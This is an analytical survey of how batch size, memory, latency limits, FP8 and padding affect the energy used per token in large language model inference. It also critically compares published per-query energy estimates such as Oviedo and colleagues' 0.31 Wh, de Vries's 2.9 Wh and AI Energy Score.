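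Pronk and Zhao (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, sent between 5 and 5,000 short requests at once to a PC with two consumer GPUs. For small models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, energy per request fell until about 100 simultaneous requests and then levelled off. The largest model levelled off earlier, at about 40. Their software read the power sensors only every 15 seconds, so the figures for the smallest loads are less reliable than those for the plateau.

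Context length explains part of the disagreement. Vellaisamy and colleagues generated 512-token answers with Llama-3.2-1B on an H200, one request at a time and in batches of 16. Batching cut energy per token by a factor of 11.2 with 512-token prompts, 6.0 with 2,048-token prompts, and 3.7 with 4,096-token prompts. A request with a longer context has a larger cache to read, so b in the formula grows and batching saves less. In the toy case, a request with 10,000 tokens of context would add 0.39 milliseconds instead of 0.05. At the same power levels, no batch could then cut energy per token by a factor of more than about six.

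| Study | Hardware | Batch sizes compared | Fall in energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Armour | Eight H100s | 1 and saturated | 6.6 times (2.9 to 18.5) |
| Chung and colleagues | H100 and B200 | Range of maximum settings | 3 to 5 times |
| Verma | One H100 | 1 and 64 | 32 to 47 times |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues, 1-billion-parameter model | One H200 | 1 and 16 | 3.7 to 11.2 times |

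The measured saving also depends on the batch size at which a sweep starts, because the first few requests added to a batch save the most energy per token. In the toy case, energy per token falls by a factor of 34 between a batch of 1 and a batch of 256. A batch of 8 takes 5.4 milliseconds, so a sweep from 8 to 256 would show a factor of 4.5 if the chip draws 300 watts at a batch of 8, or 9 if it draws 600. A factor of 3 to 5 from a sweep of production settings is therefore compatible with a much larger factor measured from one request.

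In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests, batching reduced energy per token more for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones. With 512-token prompts and 10-token answers, a batch of 16 cut energy per token by a factor of 12.6 for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and by a factor of 6.3 for Llama-3.2-1B, a dense model that uses a similar number of parameters per token. They ran each expert as a separate multiplication, so a single request produced many small jobs that left the GPU underused. Production engines often fuse these jobs, so the difference may be smaller there.

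### What ends the fall

#### A saturated GPU

Chung and colleagues attribute the plateau to utilisation, because a larger batch can't make a GPU much busier once it is nearly fully busy. Qwen 3 Coder 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, approached this point on one B200 at a batch size of about 512. Raising the batch limit further adds little throughput and makes every user wait longer for each token.

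A chip can be busy because its arithmetic units are full or because its memory connection is. The toy case stops improving because of memory. At 256 requests, the caches take 12.8 milliseconds to read and the weights only 5. The arithmetic for each token takes about 16 billion operations, two for each of the model's 8 billion weights, so 256 tokens need about 4.1 trillion. NVIDIA quotes 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, but this assumes that the chip can skip half of the operations because they involve zeros. At half that speed, the arithmetic takes about 4 milliseconds of a 17.8-millisecond step.

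Researchers have not settled how often real servers are in this position. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) criticises earlier work for assuming, without detailed profiling, that large batches fully use the arithmetic units. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports that vLLM's throughput flattened at large batch sizes, particularly with longer prompts and answers, which fits a memory limit. *SLIM* (2026) notes that several studies attribute the plateau to KV cache transfer, but says its fundamental causes remain poorly characterised. A server that is also processing new prompts keeps its arithmetic units busier than a decode-only calculation suggests, so the limit may vary with traffic.

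The best way to lower the plateau depends on what causes it. If cache reads are the limit, a model with a smaller cache would use less energy per token even at very large batch sizes, while a chip with faster arithmetic would barely help.

#### Full memory

Many servers run out of memory before energy per token levels off. Chung and colleagues ran the large reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on eight B200s and raised the batch size until no more requests fit. Throughput was still rising linearly and energy per token was still falling when they reached that limit. With longer answers, memory runs out at a smaller batch size.

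The clearest case in their study is GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. On a single H100, memory limited the server to a batch size of 64. Adding a second H100 raised the limit to 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%, even though two GPUs drew power. The weights take about 65 GB, according to Yang and Armour's list of models. If vLLM can use about 74 GB of an 80 GB card, one H100 has roughly 8 GB left for caches, and two have about 82 GB. The second GPU therefore gives the server about ten times the cache space. The true ratio is probably higher, because the software's working memory must also fit in the remaining space.

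The same model gained nothing from a second B200. One B200 has 180 GB of memory, enough for a batch of 3,072, so another GPU only added communication. Chung and colleagues found that adding GPUs at a fixed batch size raised energy per token in every comparison on the B200 and in 93% of those on the H100. Fernandez and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model with one request at a time. When they split it across two GPUs, energy rose by 29% and answers arrived 40% sooner. With four GPUs, the figures were 55% and 61%.

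A larger model can use less energy per answer than a smaller one if its more compact cache allows a larger batch. Chung, Liu and colleagues compared two Microsoft models on one A100, Phi-3 Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Phi-3 Small with 7 billion. Mini's cache takes three times as much memory as Small's, so its batch stopped growing earlier. At large batch settings, Small used less energy per answer.

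Energy per token starts to rise again if the operator sets the batch limit above what memory can hold. Chung, Liu and colleagues deliberately overloaded a server running the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral Nemo. The server had to pause requests and restore them later, which used energy without producing new tokens. Recomputing the paused requests' caches, vLLM's default, consistently used more energy than copying them to the host's main memory and back.

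#### Latency limits

A larger batch makes each user wait longer between tokens. In the toy case, the wait grows from 5 milliseconds with one request to 18 milliseconds with 256, a difference readers would not notice. Steps take much longer with larger models and longer contexts, so to limit the wait an operator may have to stop adding requests while the energy per token is still falling.

Chung, Liu and colleagues worked out how much energy a relaxed time limit saves for Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed a chatbot that may take up to 100 milliseconds per token, or about 7.5 words per second, which is faster than most people read. The most efficient configuration within that limit took 77 milliseconds per token and used 44% less energy per answer than the fastest configuration. Programmers often need a whole piece of code before they can use any of it, so a coding service would have to limit the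 total time and might have less room to slow down.

The latency limit can also change which hardware is more efficient. Chung and colleagues compared one B200 with two H100s running Qwen 3 30B A3B Thinking under a 50-millisecond limit. The pair of H100s stayed within the limit at a batch size of 128, while the B200 did so only at 64, and the H100s used less energy per token. Across all three latency limits tested, the B200 was still more efficient in 88% of the comparisons.

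#### A slow CPU

Before each step, the CPU determines which answers have finished and which requests to run next. Chung, Liu and colleagues recorded an H100's power over time while it served Llama 3.1 8B and saw it dip at regular intervals as the GPU waited for the CPU. This pause adds to the shared part of the step, so a larger batch divides the energy used during it among more tokens. If the CPU needed 2 milliseconds between steps in the toy case, each step for a batch of 64 would take about a quarter longer.

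The CPU can also keep the batch from growing, because it has to convert each picture or video into a form the model accepts. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 VL 8B, which accepts images and video, ran with much smaller batches than the text version, even though much of the memory set aside for caches was unused. Across three sizes of Qwen 3 model, image prompts used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as text, and video prompts used 1.3 to 15 times as much. Part of the increase comes from encoding the pictures. For the 8B model, however, preparation on the CPU became a severe bottleneck, and a faster GPU would only have been idle for longer.

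### When a saving depends on the batch size

The weights in these examples use the BF16 format, which takes 2 bytes per number. Many model developers also publish versions in FP8, which takes 1 byte. FP8 can save energy because it halves the weight data the chip has to read and lets the chip do more operations per second. Chung and colleagues compared the two formats at matching batch sizes and found that FP8 saved energy only when the batch was large.

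| Batch size | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy with FP8 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% | +13% to +56% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% to +32% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29% to 0% |

FP8 adds extra operations to convert numbers between formats and rescale them. At small batch sizes these operations take up much of the step, and the chip's faster FP8 arithmetic is underused. Once the batch is large enough to use that arithmetic, the faster multiplications save more energy than the extra operations use. For Qwen 3 235B on eight H100s, the crossover came at a batch size of 32. One model in the study, Qwen 3 Coder 480B, used more energy in FP8 at every batch size. A limitation in vLLM at the time forced its FP8 version to divide the attention work unevenly among the GPUs, so GPUs that finished early had to wait for the slowest.

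Yang and Armour found a larger saving under saturated serving. Across 28 matched pairs, FP8 used 27% less energy than BF16, and the typical model's benchmark score hardly changed. Their server set the batch size automatically, whereas Chung and colleagues held it equal for both formats. Smaller weights leave more memory for caches, so the FP8 versions could probably run more requests together, which would add to the saving.

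Speculative decoding shows the opposite pattern. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Fernandez and colleagues found that this saved up to 29% of the energy at batch sizes of 16 or fewer but used 26% more at a batch size of 128, when those units were already busy. The batch size at which it stops saving energy depends on the method and the software. In Verma's tests of EAGLE3, a newer draft method, throughput at 64 requests was still 13% to 23% higher than with ordinary decoding, although Verma did not report energy for those runs.

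Measuring one request at a time could therefore suggest that FP8 wastes energy and speculative decoding saves it, while measuring a full server could suggest the opposite for both.

### Padding in static batches

In a static batch, energy can rise again at much smaller sizes than any of these limits suggests. Delavande and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 with Hugging Face's Transformers library, in static batches of up to 16 requests. The prompts were polite chat messages, and most answers had 10 to 300 tokens.

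The first measure was energy per useful input token, which counts prompt tokens without the padding. It was lowest at a batch size of two and nearly 25% higher at 16. Padding increased the energy used in prefill with every increase in batch size, while decode used the least energy at a batch size of four. Beyond four, the longer padded rows made every attention step use more energy, and this outweighed what the requests saved by sharing the weights.

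When Delavande and colleagues counted padding as well, batching appeared to save much more energy. Total energy per input token fell to about 65% of its level for a single request, and the gains in decode levelled off at around four requests. Counting padding overstates what users get for the energy, because it treats dummy tokens as useful output.

Energy per output token, by contrast, kept falling up to a batch size of 16. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in energy per useful input token. A fixed set of requests has a fixed number of prompt tokens and answer tokens, so dividing the same energy by either number should give curves of the same shape. The averaging method might explain the difference. If the results were averaged batch by batch, single requests with very short answers would have a very high energy per output token, because one prompt's prefill is spread over perhaps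 ten tokens. Larger batches would smooth out these extremes. The paper does not address the discrepancy, so the finding that two is the best batch size is less certain than the effect of padding on prefill.

Continuous batching avoids this extra energy use because the server processes each request at its actual length, without padding. A 200-token request therefore takes the same energy to serve beside a 4,000-token request as beside another short one, apart from its share of the longer step. In the formula, b depends on each request's own length, not on the longest in the batch. The server also replaces finished requests with new ones, which keeps B high as long as others are waiting.

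Continuous batching adds scheduling overhead. Fernandez and colleagues found that this overhead outweighed the benefit at small batch sizes, so continuous batching saved energy only at larger ones. They add that their test probably understates the benefit, because they drew all the requests from one dataset, where prompt and answer lengths vary less than in mixed traffic.

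## The case for estimating at production batch sizes

One way to estimate the energy cost of a query is to assume the batch sizes of a large commercial service, since such services handle most queries. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this approach in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, later published in *Joule*. All eight of them work for Microsoft. They argue that many public estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because they come from small tests unlike a commercial service.

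### Why assume a full batch

Operators have a strong financial reason to fill their batches, because they would have to buy many more GPUs to handle the same traffic with nearly empty ones.

Oviedo and colleagues cite a count of 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day in July 2025. A server with eight H100s that handles one request at a time might generate 100 tokens per second, which is within the range that Yang and Armour measured. At that speed, a 300-token answer takes 3 seconds, so 2.5 billion answers a day would keep about 87,000 servers, or nearly 700,000 GPUs, busy around the clock. With a full batch, a large model can reach 2,000 tokens per second, and about 4,300 servers would be enough. A company might own 700,000 GPUs, but it would have no reason to run them one request at a time.

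The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) compares batching to running a dishwasher with a full load. Running the machine with one plate in it would overstate the energy normally needed to wash a plate. Similarly, testing one request at a time measures a condition that is rare on a busy server, and multiplying the result by billions of queries overstates total energy use.

### The formula

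For one query, Oviedo and colleagues calculate

energy in Wh = PUE × P × L / (3.6 × T).

- P is the power draw of one server in kilowatts. The server has eight H100s and a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. Earlier studies of busy servers reported an average of around 70% of the maximum, which gives 7.14 kW.
- L is the number of tokens in the answer.
- T is the server's throughput, in output tokens per second across all requests.
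- PUE adds the data centre's cooling and other overhead.
- The 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours.

Oviedo and colleagues also divide by an efficiency factor, which they set to 1 except when they estimate the effect of future improvements.

Prompt tokens and batch size affect the result only through T. A server that processes long prompts spends more of its time on prefill and produces fewer output tokens per second.

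At a throughput of 2,000 tokens per second (a round number for illustration), the server produces the 300 tokens of an example answer in 0.15 seconds. At 7.14 kW, that uses 1.07 kilojoules, or 0.30 Wh, and a PUE of 1.2 raises it to 0.36 Wh.

The query's share of the server's time is 0.15 seconds, but if each user receives 20 tokens per second, the answer takes 15 seconds to arrive. At that rate, the server must run about 100 requests at once to produce 2,000 tokens per second.

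At 400 tokens per second, the same answer takes 0.75 seconds of server time and 1.8 Wh. Throughput could be this low because the batch is nearly empty, but the server would then draw less than 7.14 kW and the answer would take somewhat less than 1.8 Wh. Long prompts could also make throughput this low on a full server. In the benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues use, eight H100s running Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, produce 3,662 tokens per second with 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. With 20,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, they produce 370.

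### The simulation

Real queries vary, so Oviedo and colleagues run the formula on 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE. Server power mostly falls between 40% and 90% of the maximum, and PUE between 1.05 and 1.40. Every prompt has 500 tokens. Answer lengths follow an exponential distribution, so longer answers are increasingly rare. The median answer is 300 tokens in the ordinary case, and half of the answers have between 129 and 618. For reasoning models and long agent tasks, which they call test-time scaling, the median is 5,000 tokens.

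Throughput comes from published benchmarks by NVIDIA, mostly for its own serving software, TensorRT-LLM. These cover only certain combinations of prompt and answer length. To fill the gaps, Oviedo and colleagues fit an equation to each model's benchmark results:

log T = β₀ + β₁ × log(prompt length) + β₂ × log(answer length).

The three β values are constants fitted to the data. The predicted throughput is capped at the highest value in the benchmarks so that it cannot become implausibly high for very long answers.

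Oviedo and colleagues simulate five open models. Their headline figure pools the three with more than 200 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra), which they consider a reasonable stand-in for closed models such as GPT-4o. They simulate DeepSeek-R1 on ten H100s instead of eight and scale the power to match.

| Model or group | Median energy per query | Interquartile range |
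|---|---|---|
| Models above 200 billion parameters | 0.31 Wh | 0.16–0.60 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 Wh | 0.19–0.68 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 Wh | 0.05–0.17 Wh |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.06 Wh | 0.03–0.11 Wh |
| Models above 200 billion parameters, long answers | 3.91 Wh | 2.15–7.05 Wh |

The interquartile range contains the middle half of the simulated queries. Most of it reflects the spread of answer lengths rather than uncertainty in the estimate. The estimators disagree about how full the batch is, but the simulation never varies this, so the range does not reflect their disagreement.

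Long answers have almost 17 times as many tokens but raise the median energy only by a factor of 13, to 3.91 Wh. This is mainly because the fitted throughput rises with answer length, up to the cap, as the prompt's prefill becomes a smaller share of the work.

The median also doesn't show how much the longest answers add to total energy use. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each. This includes a factor of 1.31 for idle capacity and networking, which the per-query figures leave out. Without it, the average is about 0.56 Wh, 1.8 times the median. If one query in ten is long, the daily total rises to 1.7 GWh.

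Multiplying a published median energy per query by the number of queries underestimates total energy use. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities. They found that this method understates the total by a factor of about 3.4, partly because a few heavy requests use most of the energy and partly because one visible prompt can trigger several model calls.

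### The figures it is meant to correct

Oviedo and colleagues compare their estimates with earlier ones, which they sort by whether they reflect production conditions. The production group consists of company disclosures, outside estimates for closed services, and measurements of open models on fully loaded GPUs. Many of these measurements come from ML.ENERGY, the benchmark project of Chung, Liu and colleagues. The non-production group consists of a 2023 estimate by de Vries, two figures from the IEA, and a result from AI Energy Score, a public benchmark that runs one request at a time.

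They convert the results to H100s and the FP8 format where they can. The table shows the main comparisons after conversion.

| Figure | What it describes | Wh per query | Estimate by Oviedo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Average ChatGPT query, no method given | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| ML.ENERGY | Llama 3.1 405B, GPUs only | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| ML.ENERGY | Llama 3.1 70B, GPUs only | 0.04 | 0.09 |
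| ML.ENERGY | Mixtral 8x22B, GPUs only | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| de Vries | Average ChatGPT query in early 2023 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| IEA | Mixtral 8x22B in test conditions, GPUs only | about 1.25 | 0.06 |
| AI Energy Score | Llama 3.1 70B, one request at a time, GPUs only | 1.01 | 0.09 |

The claim that non-production figures are 4 to 20 times too high comes from comparisons like the last three. The low end appears to come from the IEA's figure for DeepSeek-R1. Oviedo and colleagues print the same interquartile range in that row as for Llama 3.1 405B, probably by mistake, so the factor of 4 is less reliable than the factor of 20. The high figures differ from the estimates for various reasons, only some of which involve batching.

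#### De Vries's 2.9 Wh

In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023), de Vries wrote that a ChatGPT request used at most 2.9 Wh. The figure is based on a cost model in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (2023), by Patel and Ahmad of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They assumed 13 million daily users with 15 responses each, or 195 million responses a day, and calculated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers with eight A100 GPUs each. Running at their full power of 6.5 kW each, the servers would use 564 MWh a day, or 2.9 Wh per response.

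Oviedo and colleagues call this figure outdated and say it involves no batching and no serving engine. The first criticism is fair, but the second does not fit a number that starts from an estimate of a whole fleet. Patel and Ahmad assumed the GPUs did arithmetic at twice the rate FasterTransformer achieved, which would be hard to reach one request at a time. They also assumed the hardware sat idle half the time, and de Vries's total includes full power for every server even during those idle periods.

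The estimates differ most in the answer length they assume. Patel and Ahmad assumed 2,000 tokens per response, so 2.9 Wh per query is about 5.2 joules per token. The 0.31 Wh estimate assumes 300 tokens, which is 3.7 joules per token. The estimates differ by a factor of nine per query but only 1.4 per token, even though the older one assumes an older GPU at full power.

De Vries cited two other sources to support the figure. The chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had said that a chatbot exchange probably cost ten times as much as a search, which at 0.3 Wh per search suggests about 3 Wh. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, had averaged 3.96 Wh per request in a trial. The chairman's remark was about cost, not energy, and the 0.3 Wh came from a 2009 Google post, so neither number is strong evidence about ChatGPT.

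#### The IEA's tests

The IEA ran open models on H100s, measured only the GPUs' energy use, and warned that real services were likely to differ from these controlled experiments. A model with 1.7 billion parameters used about 0.1 Wh for a text task, Llama 3.3 70B used around 4 Wh, and Mixtral 8x22B used nearly 6 Wh.

Oviedo and colleagues list the IEA's figures as having no batching. But the agency also used another study's measurements to estimate the effect of batches of two, four and eight requests, and found that batching roughly halved the energy per task. The 1.25 Wh figure for Mixtral was about 2.1 Wh before conversion to FP8, which is much closer to the IEA's batched results than to the 6 Wh for a single request, so it probably describes a small batch. The criticism still holds in a weaker form, because a large service would run batches far bigger than eight.

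The IEA has since lowered its estimates. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), it says that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, and that a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television does in the same time. According to Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the agency's 2026 report gives about 0.05 Wh for a medium text query and 0.3 Wh for a large one, counting only the GPUs. The whole data centre could use up to twice as much. These figures are close to those of Oviedo and colleagues.

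#### Altman's 0.34 Wh

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh. This is close to 0.31 Wh, but Altman did not say which models or answer lengths the figure covered, or whether anyone had measured it, so Ritchie gave it little weight. Altman's figure is also an average, and Oviedo and colleagues' own average for ordinary queries is closer to 0.56 Wh, or 0.73 Wh with idle capacity and networking.

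Google's measured 0.24 Wh is much better documented, but it is for a different company's chips and models of undisclosed size. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference*, a commentary on the *Joule* paper, points out that such disclosures are hard to compare because they use different boundaries, workloads and units.

Two outside estimates for GPT-4o also came close to 0.31 Wh. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) used the speed of OpenAI's service to estimate 0.42 Wh for a 300-token answer. The research group Epoch AI calculated 0.3 Wh for 500 tokens, and in 2026 put a chatbot message at 0.6 Wh. Both GPT-4o estimates also had to assume how many requests share a GPU, so their agreement is weak evidence of how full the batches are.

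### How far to trust the throughput

Halving T in the formula doubles the energy, so the estimate is only as accurate as its throughput figures. NVIDIA produced these under saturated serving, not in a working service, and had an interest in showing its chips at their best. A real service's latency limits can also keep its batches below the size that gives the highest throughput.

Throughput benchmarks can differ even under similar conditions. Oviedo and colleagues list two results for Llama 3.1 405B, 2,050 and 3,662 tokens per second, both with the same number of H100s, FP8 format, 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. The formula then gives energy figures that differ by a factor of 1.8, though both servers are supposed to be full.

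The list has thirteen results for Llama 3.1 405B but only three each for DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra, two of the three models the 0.31 Wh figure is based on. An equation with three adjustable constants can pass through three points exactly, so a good fit for these two models is little evidence that the equation predicts other answer lengths well. For Nemotron Ultra, Oviedo and colleagues used the highest benchmark figure instead of the equation.

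#### Long answers

The benchmarks stop at about 4,000 output tokens, and the simulation holds throughput constant beyond that length. More than half of the simulated long answers exceed it. On a real server, long answers reduce throughput because their KV caches are larger. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for long answers is therefore probably too low.

Throughput starts to fall within the range of answer lengths that the benchmarks cover. With 128-token prompts, Llama 3.1 405B produces 4,572 tokens per second when answers have 2,048 tokens and 2,911 when they have 4,096, a drop of 36%. Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B drop by 28% and 27%. If throughput for long answers were a third below the assumed level, those answers would use 50% more energy than estimated.

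The abstract of the *Joule* version attributes the higher energy use of long queries partly to reduced concurrency, meaning fewer requests running together. In the simulation that Oviedo and colleagues describe in the preprint, however, a long answer uses more energy only because it has more tokens, since the cap keeps throughput from falling.

#### Long prompts

The main simulation gives every query a 500-token prompt, which suits a short chat but not a request with a long document attached. In a supplementary test, Oviedo and colleagues counted both prompt and output tokens in L. With 500-token prompts, this changed the median by no more than 6.5%. With 5,000-token prompts, the ordinary queries split into two groups, because prefill accounted for most of the energy of queries with short answers. They warn that prompts of around 100,000 tokens would use substantially more energy than their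 method predicts, though a service can avoid some of the extra energy use by reusing stored caches.

### How the authors defend the estimate

#### Agreement with independent measurements

Their strongest reply is that other researchers metered real GPUs and got similar results. All the production-scale figures they compiled fall within their interquartile ranges, except one value for Llama 3.1 70B that is just below the range. For Llama 3.1 405B, they use measurements from two separate groups, ML.ENERGY and Caravaca and colleagues, and both come to 0.21 Wh after conversion.

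The agreement is looser than this suggests, because most of the measurements cover only the GPUs, whereas the estimates cover the whole server and the building. At Google, the rest of the server and the data centre's overhead add a little over half to the energy of the accelerators. Applying the same proportion to the ML.ENERGY figures gives about 0.33 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B and about 0.06 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B. The estimates of 0.39 Wh and 0.09 Wh are good matches for a method that involves no metering.

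Mixtral 8x22B fits less well. ML.ENERGY measured 0.18 Wh in the BF16 format, and Oviedo and colleagues divided this by 1.7 because NVIDIA reports that FP8 raises throughput by that factor on average. But Yang and Armour found that FP8 saved only 27% of the energy under saturated serving. That would give 0.13 Wh for the GPUs and about 0.2 Wh for the whole data centre, so the estimate of 0.06 Wh would be too low by a factor of more than three.

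A similar problem affects the comparison for long answers. ML.ENERGY measured 7.45 Wh per query for DeepSeek-R1 on B200 GPUs, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues multiplied this by 2.8, the B200's throughput advantage over the H100, to get 20.9 Wh on H100s. But a B200 also draws more power than an H100, so its energy advantage is smaller. Scaling instead by the 47% to 82% gain in arithmetic per watt that they cite elsewhere would give 11 to 14 Wh on H100s, which is still within their estimated range.

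The formula estimates energy from a known throughput reasonably well, at least for large dense models. But the ML.ENERGY measurements also come from servers running large batches, so they cannot show whether a commercial service consistently runs batches that large. Only figures from working services, such as Google's, can provide evidence of that.

#### An estimate that may be too high

The baseline includes only common techniques such as continuous batching and KV caching. Many services have since made other improvements, including separate GPUs for prefill and decode, speculative decoding and newer hardware. Oviedo and colleagues estimate the possible gains by changing the efficiency factor in the formula.

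| Improvement | Assumed gain | Median energy per ordinary query |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1 | 0.31 Wh |
| Hardware and data centre | 1.5–2.5 times | 0.16 Wh |
| Serving software and routing | 1.5–5 times | 0.11 Wh |
| Model design | 1.5–10 times | 0.08 Wh |

They expect a combined reduction of 8 to 20 times. A service that already uses some of these methods could be well below 0.31 Wh, which could offset part of the error from batches that are less than full. But the gains come from separate studies with different baselines, and some depend on batch size. Speculative decoding, for example, can waste energy in large batches, so adding its gain to a full-batch estimate could double-count the gain from using idle arithmetic units.

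They also checked the assumption that power and throughput vary independently. Because a busier server draws more power, they ran a version in which power rises with throughput, from 2.7 kW when idle to 90% of the maximum. This raised the median by 3% for ordinary queries and by 20% for long ones.

#### Working for a provider

Microsoft runs AI services and has a commercial interest in low published figures, and Oviedo and colleagues warn policymakers against alarmist claims based on narrow benchmarks. They defend their estimate by saying that every input comes from open models and public performance data, so anyone can check the calculation. This openness makes the comparisons in this section possible, but it also means that the paper contains no measurements from Microsoft's own services, which could have shown directly how many requests share a GPU.

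#### The factor for uneven demand

Traffic rises and falls over the day, so a fleet large enough for the peak has spare capacity at night. When Oviedo and colleagues estimate the total for a billion queries, they multiply by 1.31 to allow for this and for other equipment. The factor is the product of three terms:

1.08 × 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.31.

The factor of 1.08 accounts for uneven demand. The estimate assumes that load varies smoothly over the day between 50% and 100% of capacity, averaging 75%, and that a server's power rises linearly from 2.7 kW when idle to 11.3 kW at full load. A server at full load all day uses 271.2 kWh. One that follows the daily cycle uses 219.6 kWh, or 81% as much, while doing 75% of the work, so the same work takes 0.81 / 0.75 = 1.08 times as much energy. One of the 1.10 factors covers network equipment, which accounts for 8.15% of peak power in an NVIDIA reference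 design, rounded up to 10%. The other covers spare machines kept ready for failures and traffic spikes.

Garland and Heneghan, who have no connection with Microsoft, use the same 1.31 in their model. They call the terms for demand and spare machines illustrative assumptions, not measured properties of any provider.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that power rises in a straight line from idle to full. At about a quarter of its highest measured throughput, the Blackwell server in *Where Does the Energy Go?* drew 86% of the power it drew at that highest throughput. If servers in a large fleet behaved like that, the same daily cycle would give a factor of about 1.27 instead of 1.08, and the full factor would be about 1.54. The original full factor raises the median of 0.31 Wh to 0.41 Wh, and the higher one raises it to 0.48 Wh. Under these assumptions, ordinary daily swings in traffic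 would therefore raise the estimate by about half at most, far less than the factor of nine between it and de Vries's 2.9 Wh.

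## The case for measuring one request at a time

Some researchers measure models one request at a time to compare them under equal conditions. Oviedo and colleagues count such results among the figures they consider 4 to 20 times too high. That is a fair criticism of anyone who multiplies the results by a service's daily queries, but the benchmarks are meant for comparing models.

### Why one is a convenient number

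Anyone testing with larger batches has to pick a size, and no size suits every model. According to Chung and colleagues' measurements, a batch size of 256 would be too large for GPT-OSS 120B on one H100 and too small to fill a B200 running Qwen 3 Coder 30B.

Chung and colleagues compare models at whichever configuration gives each its lowest energy use. This method takes a lot of work (their study covers 1,858 configurations of 46 models), and its results depend on how well the serving software available at the time supports each model.

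At a batch size of one, any model that fits in the hardware can run. There is no queue or padding, and someone repeating the test doesn't have to recreate a traffic pattern. People also usually run models on a laptop this way, one question at a time.

### AI Energy Score

Hugging Face proposed a public rating in *Energy Scores for AI Models* (2024), modelled on Energy Star, the US government's efficiency programme for appliances. The proposal held the batch size and the number of generated tokens constant. The company launched the rating, AI Energy Score, with Salesforce and Cohere as partners. It initially covered 166 models and ten tasks, including text generation, summarization and image generation (*Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*, 2025).

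For each task, the project runs a model ten times on 1,000 inputs, drawn equally from three datasets, and averages the energy. The tests run on H100s with 80 GB of memory and use Hugging Face's Transformers library. Text generation uses FP16, a format with 2 bytes per number. The software also records the energy of the CPU and main memory, but the score includes only GPU energy, in watt-hours per 1,000 queries. Developers of closed models can run a packaged version of the test themselves and upload the logs.

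AI Energy Score uses a batch size of one, which according to its documentation gives a "fair and consistent assessment of each model's performance under identical conditions". The documentation also acknowledges that large services often use bigger batches to get more out of their hardware.

Each model also gets one to five stars relative to others in its class. Class A models are small enough for a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, class B models need one H100, and class C models need several. The class A tests still run on an H100, so their scores don't measure energy use on a home computer.

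The second version, released in December 2025, covered reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Fortune (2025) reported that across 40 open models, those with reasoning switched on used 30 times as much energy on average as those without it. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce led the work.

A "query" in the ordinary text-generation task is much smaller than a chatbot exchange. Its prompts average 369 tokens, and a configuration file that Hugging Face published for a run of an 8-billion-parameter model fixes the answer at ten tokens. That run used an A100, so it was not official, but the official scores are consistent with ten-token answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.38 Wh per 1,000 queries, or 63 joules each. Verma measured 4.03 joules per token for the same model with one request at a time, so ten tokens would take about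 40 joules, leaving a plausible 23 or so for the prompt. At 4.03 joules per token, a 300-token answer would take about 1,200 joules.

### Intelligence per Watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, studied how many queries could move from data centres to personal machines. They tested more than 20 local models (those that use at most 20 billion parameters per token) on eight accelerators, from an Apple M4 Max to data-centre GPUs. The test set had about a million queries, mostly from real ChatGPT conversations and a collection of reasoning problems.

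Their main metric is accuracy divided by average power in watts. A slow chip that draws little power can still score well on this metric because it ignores time, so they also report accuracy per joule, which divides accuracy by power multiplied by time. From 2023 to 2025, the best combination of local model and chip improved 5.3 times in accuracy per watt but 18 times in accuracy per joule, since newer chips also finish sooner.

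The study ran most tests with one query at a time, both "to isolate intrinsic model-accelerator efficiency from system-level scheduling" and because this is standard practice for local models. A laptop with one user actually runs at batch size one. This leaves the GPU underused, but the user still pays for the wasted electricity.

The comparison between laptop and data centre is harder to interpret. With one query at a time on both, NVIDIA's B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule of the M4 Max. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use this to show how much laptop chips could improve, and equal batch sizes make sense for that purpose. But data centres serve many queries at once. In a separate test on cloud hardware, a batch of 64 gave 11 to 20 times the accuracy per joule of a single query. If the same factor applied to the B200, its advantage over the laptop would be 18 to 46 times for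 the same model.

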